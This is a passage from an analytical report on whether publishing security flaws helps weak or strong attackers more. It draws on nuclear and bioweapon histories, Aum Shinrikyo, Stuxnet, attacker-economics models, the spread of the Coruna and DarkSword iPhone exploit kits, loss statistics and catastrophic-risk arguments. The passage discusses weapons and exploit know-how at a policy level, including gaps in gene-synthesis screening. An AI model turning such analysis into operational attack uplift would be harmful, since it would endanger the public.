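MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. They said a new designer took five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of what designers know and found it impossible.

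The closest parallel to publication is a country receiving someone else's bomb design. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. Britain took five years and had to change the design along the way, even though it had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. American officials said that Pakistan received a proven design from China and then spent several years mastering it.

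These histories don't isolate the effect of missing know-how. Most of the countries also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Many of the American designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. Every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked, which is evidence against the view that the skill is nearly impossible to acquire without a teacher. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The evidence that missing know-how causes a long and expensive delay is stronger than the evidence that it is a permanent barrier.

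Copying a success is also easier than attempting something that may be impossible. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that Britain's first test, in 1952, helped persuade the French that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb. Announcing that a software flaw exists can have a similar effect. The forum post about PHP2Shell gave no technical details, but any capable reader could learn from it which program to search. Someone who announces a flaw but withholds the details may therefore still help elite attackers, who need the least help.

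### The cult that could not grow a weapon

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that tried to hasten the apocalypse with biological and chemical weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme, drawing on interviews that former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues conducted with cult members. Danzig and his colleagues published their report through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2011. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level.

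In 1990 the cult sprayed large amounts of a liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, a very potent poison, near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two US naval bases. Danzig and his colleagues estimated that the cult had produced 450 metric tons of the liquid. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice the attacks. Mice exposed to the liquid showed no effects, and neither did a cult member who reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. Later attacks with anthrax bacteria also harmed no one, most likely because the cult had only a vaccine strain.

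The same cult killed people with sarin, a nerve agent. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The comparison is useful because the leaders, money and motive were the same in both programmes, but it covers only one very strange group. Bleek thinks bungling contributed as much to the biological programme's failure as the task's difficulty did, and warns that later groups may be less inept.

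Individual skill is only part of the explanation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that organisation and other intangible factors hold back biological weapons programmes, and that secret programmes suffer most because secrecy keeps knowledge from spreading among their own staff. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed her book developing this argument in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning, political interference and secrecy led staff to follow "correct" procedures and even to fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. Aum Shinrikyo lost some of its know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

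In 2011 and 2012, officials worried that terrorists could copy a modified bird flu virus from two journal articles. In a review of the book, Egert points out that one of these articles, eight pages long, rested on ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team. Readers of the article get the result, but not the help of the team that produced it. Eden, however, notes that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiency, and asks whether newer gene-editing tools will need less skill.

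### Stuxnet and the struggling cyber commands

Know-how is easier to acquire in software than in biology, because a beginner who practises on a copy of a program can see within seconds whether an exploit worked. This practice mostly helps with building the exploit. An attack on a company's real network is harder to rehearse, because the network has its own unusual setup and security staff.

Stuxnet, a self-spreading program discovered in 2010, shows how much work can remain after an attacker has the exploits. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It used several zero-days in Windows to spread, but its makers also had to do three things that even a full account of every Windows flaw would not have explained: get it into a plant that was cut off from the internet, learn how the plant's controllers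 ran the centrifuges, and disrupt them without alerting the operators.

Lindsay (2013) concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that the complexity of building weapons like Stuxnet makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. He thought that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong actors over weak ones. But sabotaging a guarded factory, as Stuxnet did, is close to the hardest thing an attacker can attempt. Encrypting a hospital's files for ransom requires much less knowledge of the victim, so Stuxnet is a poor guide to what criminals can do with a published flaw.

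In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets argued that the barriers to building a military cyber force are still too high even for many governments. He listed five things that such a force needs: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that makes them work together. Publication mainly helps with exploits. Smeets considered people the most important of the five, and he included testers, system administrators and analysts as well as hackers. A state with a cyber command and a large budget may therefore still belong in the middle tier.

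### Attacks that are possible but do not pay

Some attackers could get through all five steps but would lose money by trying. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained one reason in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He distinguished attacks whose cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, such as a mass e-mail, from attacks that need effort for each person. In simplified form:

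Profit from a scalable attack = *N* · *y* · *v* − *F*

Profit from a targeted attack = *N* · (*y* · *v* − *c*)

*N* is the number of people attacked, *y* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *v* is the average gain per success. *F* is a fixed cost, and *c* is the cost of effort per person attacked.

In an invented example, a criminal spends $1,000 to attack a million people, succeeds against one in 10,000, and takes $50 from each victim, for a profit of $4,000. A rival spends $20 worth of time on each person and succeeds a hundred times as often, against one in 100. At $50 a victim, the rival earns an average of 50 cents for every $20 spent. The rival can profit only by targeting people who would each yield more than $2,000, and has to identify them beforehand. Herley concluded that targeted attackers ignore nearly everyone, which helps explain why so many people with poor security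 come to no harm.

He based his argument more on the unequal distribution of wealth and similar assets than on records of attacks. It applies to attackers who want money, whereas an intelligence agency may be willing to spend a year on one official. The argument implies that if a program can exploit a published flaw on any machine without human help, criminals will find even low-value victims worth attacking. If each victim needs individual work, only valuable organisations are at much risk, and mostly from middle-tier and elite attackers.

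In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (2017), Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams described an attacker who already has a working exploit and must decide whether to pay for another that uses a new flaw. The existing exploit loses value as users patch. Developing a new one has a fixed cost, and the only benefit is the additional machines it can reach.

Imagine a million machines, each worth five cents to the attacker. The old exploit works on 30 percent of them, and a new one would work on 50 percent. Switching would bring in another 200,000 machines, worth $10,000. If a new exploit costs $20,000, the attacker should wait until patching has reduced the old one's reach to 10 percent, when switching would add 400,000 machines and just cover the cost. (These numbers are also invented.)

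Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted from the model that mass attackers will usually exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to attack, and be slow to add new ones. Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers supported all three predictions. As in the study by Bilge and Dumitras, we can learn little about careful spies from Symantec's records. The study also predates AI that can write exploits, and such AI may have lowered the fixed cost a good deal.

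This would help explain why Mosk found no clear rise in exploited flaws when disclosures surged. A criminal who can still make money from last year's flaw has little use for dozens of new ones. Unfortunately for defenders, the same reasoning implies that fixing old flaws makes new ones more attractive. It also implies that a finder who releases a working exploit spares criminals most of the development work that would otherwise have made them wait.

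### One expert and many users

Only one person has to do the difficult work if they put the result into a program that others can run, as the hacker Mixter did with the tools used against Yahoo and eBay in 2000.

MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a similar objection, that a country seeking nuclear weapons can buy machines that embody other people's skill. Iraq tried this before the Gulf War. It bought advanced furnaces, presses, cameras and weapons-related computer programs, but in 1991 it still had no finished weapon design. A shortage of skilled staff was an important reason, although an Israeli air raid had also disabled its reactor in 1981.

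Software transfers skill from one person to another much better than physical equipment such as a furnace does. Copies of an exploit are identical, whereas two bombs built to the same plans can differ because the materials and the workers differ. But an exploit that works perfectly against one version of a program may fail against the next, and its user then needs the skill that the exploit had made unnecessary.

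| Step | What a packaged tool can do | What its user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the flaw | nearly everything | work out what went wrong if the tool fails |
| Build a reliable exploit | nearly everything, on the systems its author tested | adapt it to other versions and settings |
| Find targets | scan the internet for open systems | choose valuable victims and get into closed networks |
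| Avoid detection | disguise its files and traffic for a while | react to defenders, who learn to recognise popular tools |
| Profit or do damage | encrypt files, copy data or knock a site offline | negotiate, launder money or make sense of what was stolen |

Tools therefore help most with the first two steps, where most mass attackers drop out, and least where the attacker has to deal with people or an unfamiliar network. Weak attackers can still buy help there, since criminal markets sell services for several of the later steps. Vandals need very little for the last step, because knocking a site offline already achieves their goal.

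Suppose 40 percent of mass attackers can understand a published flaw, and 10 percent of those can build an exploit. Suppose also that 90, 80 and 70 percent of the remaining attackers get through each of the last three steps in turn. Multiplying the five shares gives an *a* of about 0.02, the value in the original invented example. A tool that takes every user through the first two steps raises *a* to about 0.5, a level at which publication did more harm than silence in that example.

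That calculation probably overstates the tool's danger, because it assumes the new users are as good at the later steps as the few who could have built the exploit themselves. If only one in five new users got through the last three steps, *a* would be 0.2. The break-even point in the example was 0.21, so releasing the tool would do slightly less harm than saying nothing.

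## How elite tools reach criminals without publication

Someone who builds an exploit and keeps it private can still lose control of it. An employee can steal it, a customer can resell it, and a victim who notices the attack can record the code and reuse it. In the invented example, ten of the 500 middle-tier groups knew the flaw at the start, and the number stayed at ten as long as the flaw was unpublished. In practice, that number can grow even if the finder says nothing.

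### Coruna's three known users

One exploit is rarely enough to take over an iPhone, because code that runs in the browser cannot reach the rest of the phone. Attackers therefore use an *exploit chain*, a series of exploits that each reach further into the phone. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) defines an *exploit kit* as a package of one or more chains, with code that checks the visiting phone and picks the chain that fits. Whoever runs the kit only has to get people to open a web page.

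Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one such kit through 2025. Its developers seem to have called it Coruna. The kit contained 23 exploits in five chains and covered versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, from 13.0 (released in September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

Google first captured part of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen people. Google did not name the customer or the company. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same kit on many Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sellers of industrial equipment, to attack selected iPhone users in one area. By December, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, the kit was on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Criminals operating from China used these sites to attack any vulnerable iPhone, wherever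 its owner was.

The exploits came with notes in fluent English, but the program the criminals installed with them wrote its logs in Chinese and searched for cryptocurrency wallets. They had probably added their own program to exploits that somebody else had built. Google learned the kit's name because the criminals once put an undisguised test version online.

The phone security company iVerify analysed the kit separately. Its *First Known Mass iOS Attack* (2026) describes the case as the first observed mass exploitation of phones by criminals using tools that a state had probably built. The company said at least 42,000 devices were affected, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. Rocky Cole, an iVerify co-founder, compared the case to EternalBlue, an exploit that leaked from the NSA and helped spread two worldwide outbreaks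 of malicious software in 2017.

Google Threat Intelligence Group could not tell how the kit had passed between these users, but thought its spread suggested an active market in "second hand" exploits. The dates show only when Google noticed each group. The three may have acquired the kit in a different order, or all from the same seller.

### The Trenchant case

Reporters soon connected Coruna to Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, who was already in prison. On October 29, 2025, he had pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted taking eight exploit components over three years. His employer meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises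 the Russian government as a customer, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

The case shows how cheaply a broker can buy stolen tools instead of developing its own. Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. SecurityWeek reports that prosecutors put the price of the stolen tools at up to $4 million, and that the State Department says the broker paid $1.3 million. The contracts also included regular payments for support after the sale, so the broker was buying some of Williams's know-how along with the code. The broker then sold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to a US Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

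The Department of Justice did not name the contractor or the tools. Uren (2025) traced Williams's career to Trenchant, the hacking division of the contractor L3Harris, while SecurityWeek calls Trenchant his "likely" employer.

The link between Trenchant and Coruna rests on other evidence. In *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, Schneier (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. He also quotes Cole, who judged from the code that these were "very likely" US government tools. Kaspersky (2026) compared the code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had found on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. It concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the same framework. The Russian government had blamed that campaign on the United States, but Kaspersky did not name a maker.

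All this makes an American origin plausible, but neither the court nor Google has established that Williams sold Coruna to the broker, that the broker sold it to Russian spies, and that criminals in China got it from them. The dates allow this sequence, since the State Department places the broker's purchases between 2022 and 2025, but it does not explain how a surveillance company's customer had the kit before the Russian group did. Williams sold eight components and Coruna had 23 exploits, but one component could contain several exploits, so the counts neither confirm nor rule out that he sold the kit.

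### Old flaws in new hands

Apple fixed the browser flaw in Coruna's newest chain on January 22, 2024, thirteen months before Google saw anyone use the kit and nearly two years before the criminals' campaign. Google could not match every exploit to a fix, but the kit did not work on the current version of iOS. Several of the flaws were zero-days when earlier attackers used them but n-days by the time the criminals used them, although CyberScoop quotes the researcher Patrick Wardle as saying that even "lowly cybercriminals" were using zero-days.

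The thefts therefore depended on slow updating as well as on the leak. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* advised the easiest defence, which was to run iOS 17.3, available since January 2024, or a newer version.

The leak still mattered, because criminals apparently could not build such a kit themselves, or did not think it worth building, and began mass attacks only when they got one ready-made. Capable attackers could have studied Apple's patches from the day they came out, yet iVerify had seen no earlier mass attack of this kind. In the formula's terms, the flaws were already public, so the leak raised *a*, the share of informed attackers who could use them. Coruna also contained unpublished techniques. Google warns that the groups now holding the kit can combine these techniques with newly found flaws, and updating an old phone does not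 prevent that.

The age of the flaws may explain why the kit changed hands. An exploit for old phones becomes less useful to a spy each time a target updates, but a thief who will rob anyone can still use it on people who never update. An owner in the spying business would therefore lose little by selling it. This is a guess about motives, since nobody has documented the sales.

### DarkSword

A second iPhone tool spread even faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an exploit chain that used six vulnerabilities, three of them as zero-days. In November 2025 Google saw one group using it against people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it saw DarkSword in Turkey, in activity it linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor. In January a different PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia. By December the suspected Russian group that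 had used Coruna was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword.

Some of these users did not understand what they had. The group in Saudi Arabia ran a version that sent some phones the wrong exploit. The Russian group left a comment in its code suggesting it did not know whether one setting was still necessary. Both could run attacks with zero-days that they may have been unable to find or even repair.

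Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3. Researchers disclosed the tool in March 2026. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a newer version was on GitHub within a week, which gave criminal groups code they could adapt. Someone may have posted it because the disclosure had ended the tool's value as a secret, but the timing alone does not prove that.

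DarkSword's first known users got it from private suppliers, and later users got it from a public leak. As with Coruna, the known large-scale criminal use came after the flaws were patched. The spies and surveillance customers had used three of the flaws before patches were available.

### How criminals buy the other steps

A criminal with an exploit kit still needs to find victims and turn access into money. MoldyRoost, the operation that Roshan and Stein describe, specialises in finding victims. Its operators did not write Coruna or DarkSword. They buy online advertisements in bulk, disguise the pages behind them, and send each visitor's iPhone the kit that matches its iOS version. Their server records which advertising campaign led to each stolen wallet. Between May 12 and November 17, 2026, Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation, which targeted people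 in over 47 countries.

Other operations sell attackers access to website visitors. One of them, DeadTag, bought an expired web address that some online shops were still loading code from, so the shops' customers loaded DeadTag's code instead. Pogorelec reports that a separate group bought traffic from DeadTag and attacked those visitors with both kits. The wider network used more than 660 such addresses, and the sites loading code from them received about 135 million visits a month. The researchers gave no count of infected phones, and most of those visitors cannot have been using a vulnerable iPhone.

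Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, divide their work in much the same way. The developers of a ransomware service write the encryption program and run the website where victims negotiate and pay. Their customers, called affiliates, break into companies and give the developers a share of each ransom. An affiliate who can't get into a company's network can buy stolen passwords or ready access from another seller. Together, these markets offer help with all five steps from a published flaw to harm.

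Most of this trade serves the middle tier. Its customers need money, contacts and some ability to make bought parts work together, which beginners usually lack. A free copy on GitHub removes the need for money and contacts, but users still have to adapt the code and attract victims.

The trade has already changed who uses iPhone spyware. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 75 percent of iVerify's detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. The company found roughly one infection per 1,000 scans on consumers' phones. The rate among all iPhones is probably lower, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to run a scan. Spyware that governments use carefully may also escape detection more often than criminals' copies do, which would make the criminals' share look larger than it is.

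### Who hears first

Publication informs defenders and attackers at the same time, though attackers sometimes act faster. When a tool spreads privately, defenders learn of it only after someone detects an attack or a theft.

| Route | Who gains first | When defenders can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a flaw | attackers and defenders together | at once, if a fix or workaround exists |
| Private resale | the buyer | when somebody detects and reports an attack |
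| Theft by an insider | the thief's customers | when the employer notices, or somebody detects an attack |
| Capture during an attack | whoever records the exploit | soon, if that person reports it |
| Public leak of a finished tool | attackers who already held it, then everyone | at once, but new attackers have less work to do |

A captured exploit can help defenders or attackers. Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation by monitoring its own office Wi-Fi, and Apple then patched the flaws Kaspersky reported. A hostile intelligence agency that recorded the same attack could have kept the exploits and used them.

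The difference in timing can reverse a decision to stay silent. Suppose that in the invented example, five of the twenty elite groups know the flaw instead of ten. Silence then causes 600 units of harm and publication causes 900. If the flaw spreads by private resale, exposure stays at 1, so each additional middle-tier group adds 10 units. Silence loses its advantage once 30 more groups have the flaw, assuming they hold it for the whole period. If the tool leaks only after patching has cut exposure to 0.2, each additional group adds 2 units.

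Getting users off vulnerable software can take a long time. On November 30, 2026, almost nine months after Google's report on Coruna, WhatsApp announced that it would require all users on vulnerable versions of iOS to update. It did not name the tools used in the attacks that prompted this. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) infers that they were probably Coruna, DarkSword or something similar.

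An agency that keeps a flaw secret has to allow for leaks as well as rediscovery. RAND's loss rates leave out secret transfers, so all eight components Williams sold could have counted as "alive" while the broker's customers were using them. The risk of theft is harder to estimate than that of rediscovery, because the thief and the buyer both have reason to keep quiet.

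## Whether a few strong attackers or many weak ones do more harm

Publication, resale and leaks all pass an attack from a few skilled attackers to many less skilled ones. The effect on total harm depends on how much damage each kind of attacker does. In the invented example, one elite attacker did as much harm as a thousand mass attackers. If each elite attacker had done a tenth as much harm, silence would have caused 200 units of harm and publication 568, so the finder should have kept quiet. If each mass attacker had done a tenth as much, even releasing a ready-made tool would have caused less harm (940 units) than silence (1,100). Ranum and Weld Pond could therefore have agreed about who knew a flaw and how fast users would patch, and still disagreed about publishing it.

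### Most reported losses come from fraud

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people and companies reported losses of $20.9 billion in about a million complaints in 2025. Fraud accounted for 85 percent of those losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Business e-mail compromise (such as false invoices) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
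| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion |
| Data breach | 3,963 | $435 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million |
| Other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and stolen phone numbers | 2,579 | $51 million |

The last three rows cover everything the FBI classes as a "cyber threat" and add up to about $518 million, or 2.5 percent of the total. Some other crimes also begin with a break-in. Breaches of personal data cost another $1.3 billion, and a fraudster may read a company's mail before sending it a false invoice. But most of the money went to people who persuaded their victims to hand it over. They did not need a software flaw, so publishing flaws can hardly have helped them.

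Most of these losses don't seem to come from amateurs, either. Cryptocurrency investment scams alone took $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These enterprises have money, staff and patience but need little technical skill, so they don't fit neatly into the elite, middle or mass group. For most other complaints, the FBI doesn't say what kind of attacker was responsible.

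### Ransomware and the middle tier

Publication matters more for ransomware, since gangs often break in through known flaws. The FBI's figure of $32 million in ransomware losses is far too low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of hiring outside help. It also omits losses from victims who report no amount or who go directly to a local FBI office.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransomware payments made worldwide in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Banks' reports to the US Treasury showed $1.1 billion in payments for 2023 and less for 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026).

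Payments are only part of the harm. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), recovering from an attack cost an average of $1.7 million. If each of the FBI's 3,611 complainants had spent that much, the total would be $6.1 billion, about 190 times the reported figure. That total is probably too high, because many complainants are likely smaller than the organisations Sophos surveyed, but the gap shows roughly how uncertain these figures are.

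The number of ransomware attacks is a poor guide to how much money attackers take. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50 percent in 2025, but payments changed little because the share of victims who paid fell from 63 percent to 29 percent. Attacks still harm victims who refuse to pay. Three weeks after a ransomware attack on the state of Nevada in August 2025, a tenth of its public websites and services were still disrupted, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025).

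Middle-tier criminals run most of this business, so they are probably the most important group in ordinary crime that depends on software flaws. Mass attackers may do more damage than the complaints show. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, an unknown number of victims never report, and someone who loses $50 has little reason to. Ten million unreported losses of that size would roughly equal all the losses in the FBI's cyber threat categories.

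### The largest losses and the states behind them

States account for a much bigger share of losses in studies of very large incidents. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined 103 incidents from 2015 to 2019 that had cost at least $20 million or exposed at least 20 million records. Organised criminals were behind 52 of them and state-affiliated groups behind only 20, but those 20 caused 43 percent of the known losses ($7.8 billion of $18 billion). The median loss was $114 million for a state-affiliated attack and $30 million for a criminal one.

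Two cases have a large effect on that 43 percent. One is NotPetya, a self-spreading program that made computers unusable in June 2017. The White House blamed the Russian military and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". NotPetya accounts for $3.5 billion of the losses in the study, and without it the states' share would be about 30 percent. The other is Facebook's $5.1 billion loss over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained users' data through an app, without needing to break into Facebook. Leaving out that loss raises the states' share to about 60 percent.

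The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021), a later study of the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations at once, attributed 58 percent of losses to states. It probably counts NotPetya again, so it does not independently confirm the earlier finding. Both studies also cover only the largest incidents, which leaves out nearly everything that mass attackers do. The median loss in the institute's wider data was about $196,000.

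Nobody knows the full cost even of NotPetya. *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (Axios, 2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and cites ESET's estimate that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. But the largest losses in the Cyentia Institute's data were at companies elsewhere, such as the American drug maker Merck. Either most Ukrainian losses never reached the public records, or ESET was measuring infected computers rather than money.

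States still cause some of the largest losses. North Korean hackers took about 59 percent of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). A single theft from the Dubai exchange Bybit took $1.5 billion, almost three times the FBI's total for all its cyber threat categories.

Strong attackers don't always rely on secret flaws. This weakens the argument Weld Pond might make from these figures, that publishing hurts strong attackers by taking secret flaws away from them. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the underlying flaw and two months before the attack. Publication therefore gave the Russian military a working tool, whether or not it already had one. Across the study,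 incidents in which attackers used known vulnerabilities cost about $8 billion.

The North Korean thefts depended even less on secret flaws. The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* reports that the hackers typically stole private keys, the codes that control cryptocurrency accounts, and still got in mainly by deceiving people. Some took jobs at the companies they meant to rob. These studies classify attackers by who sponsors them, not by whether they can find new flaws, so the losses attributed to state-sponsored attackers were not always caused by elite attackers as this report defines them.

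### Espionage has no price

In July 2025, Russian-affiliated hackers reportedly broke into the electronic filing system of the US federal courts and may have copied sealed documents from at least twelve district courts. The House Homeland Security Committee gives no estimate of the damage, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A sealed file might identify an informant who is then killed, and figures for financial losses would not include that death.

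The FBI's list of crime types has no category for espionage. The closest is theft of intellectual property, which covers counterfeit goods as well as trade secrets. Victims reported only $27 million in losses from it in 2025. The Cyentia Institute looked for losses of competitive advantage in its 103 incidents and found none it could attribute to an attack. A company that loses its designs to a foreign rival may see sales fall years later without being able to prove why, and many victims of spying never learn of it.

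Because some crime goes unreported and some spying goes undetected, no total can show whether a few strong attackers or many weak ones do more harm. In espionage, though, state agencies and the customers of spyware companies do most of the serious damage, since hobbyists have little use for a ministry's mail. A finding that exposes these groups' secret methods can therefore be worth publishing even if it creates some new petty attackers.

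### When one success is enough

Adding up average losses works badly for attacks that could kill many people. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the probability that anyone succeeds matters most.

Suppose *N* attackers each succeed with probability *p*, independently of one another. One attacker fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

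1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is small, this depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*, the expected number of successes. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Attackers | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strong | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 50,000 weak | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50,000 weak, with a defence that stops nine in ten successes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
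| 20 strong, with more reason to attack | 1 in 40 | 0.5 | 40% |

In the second row, each weak attacker is a hundred times less likely to succeed than a strong one, but there are 2,500 times as many of them. The weak group's risk would fall to the 2 percent in the first row only if each member's chance of success were about one in 2.5 million instead of one in 100,000. Nobody can measure that difference for an event that has never happened, so the formula can explain how a large group could be dangerous but can't be used to establish that a particular group is.

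Real attackers do not succeed or fail independently. Suppose all 50,000 rely on the same recipe, which has a 10 percent chance of being correct. If it is wrong, everyone fails. If it is right, each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, so each attacker's overall chance is still one in 100,000. The chance of at least one success is about 10 percent, compared with 39 percent if the attackers were independent, but if the recipe works, the expected number of successes is five. In this example, sharing a recipe lowers the chance of any disaster but raises the chance of several.

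A shared defence also affects many attackers at once. Many people who wanted to build a biological weapon would need to order genetic material from a small number of companies. If those companies screened every order properly, they could reduce all of these people's chances of success, but a gap in the screening would help them all. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 out of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

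Attackers also copy each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, observes that serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in later decades, with no new technology to explain the change. Imitation of a first successful attack makes a second more likely, though it cannot affect the chance of the first.

### Ability and the wish to kill

These calculations assume that some of the weak attackers want to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that in a large enough population some people will. He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Most people would never set one off, but some would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered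 greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". On this view, the world has been safe from them because a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

Bostrom argues that a technology's destructiveness can make up for its difficulty of use, and vice versa. If five fairly skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years without far stronger policing or global governance. Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

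Amodei adds that ability and the wish to kill may be negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague probably has years of training, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. He acknowledges exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post for almost two decades, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict him, but he replies that the people who succeed at difficult attacks will be able ones, even if most people with the motive are not. He fears that AI will give people who want to kill the ability they now lack.

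His account of Aum Shinrikyo mistakenly describes Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, as the cult's leader. The leader was Shoko Asahara, who was not a scientist. Asahara supplied the motive and recruited people with the skills, so a negative correlation between motive and skill among individuals gives less protection against organised groups.

### How strong the replies are

Amodei raises what he calls the best objection, that few people who could use such a weapon would choose to. A disease may infect the attacker and cannot easily be aimed at chosen victims, and an attack could take months of patient work. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and the September 11 hijackers showed that terrorists can be patient. He also says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible. If only 500 of the 50,000 weak attackers would ever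 try, and each had a one in 100,000 chance, the risk would fall from 39 percent to 0.5 percent. The objection is therefore strong if few enough people want to attack, but weaker if the weapon becomes easy to use.

Know-how is a better established barrier, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons suggest. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that mass destruction is becoming easier for individuals, and warns against relying too much on stronger government to prevent it. If nearly all weak attackers lack an essential skill, their *p* is close to zero and their number hardly matters, although a new tool could supply that skill.

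States have also caused most of the large-scale harm so far. Only states are known to have possessed nuclear weapons, and only the United States has used them in war. Bostrom treats this danger separately because ordinary leaders might attack if they feared that an enemy would strike first, so the last row of the table gives each of the twenty strong attackers a much higher chance. States' record does not show that individuals would be harmless with the same weapons, since individuals have never had them.

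When a weapon needs factories or rare materials, the few states able to make it are the greater danger. But the many weak actors could become the greater danger with a disease that a small group could make and release, if the know-how stopped being scarce. Publishing the method would then be dangerous even if several governments already knew it, because it would reach people who wanted to use the disease and had lacked only the means.

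## Whether AI helps weak attackers or strong ones more

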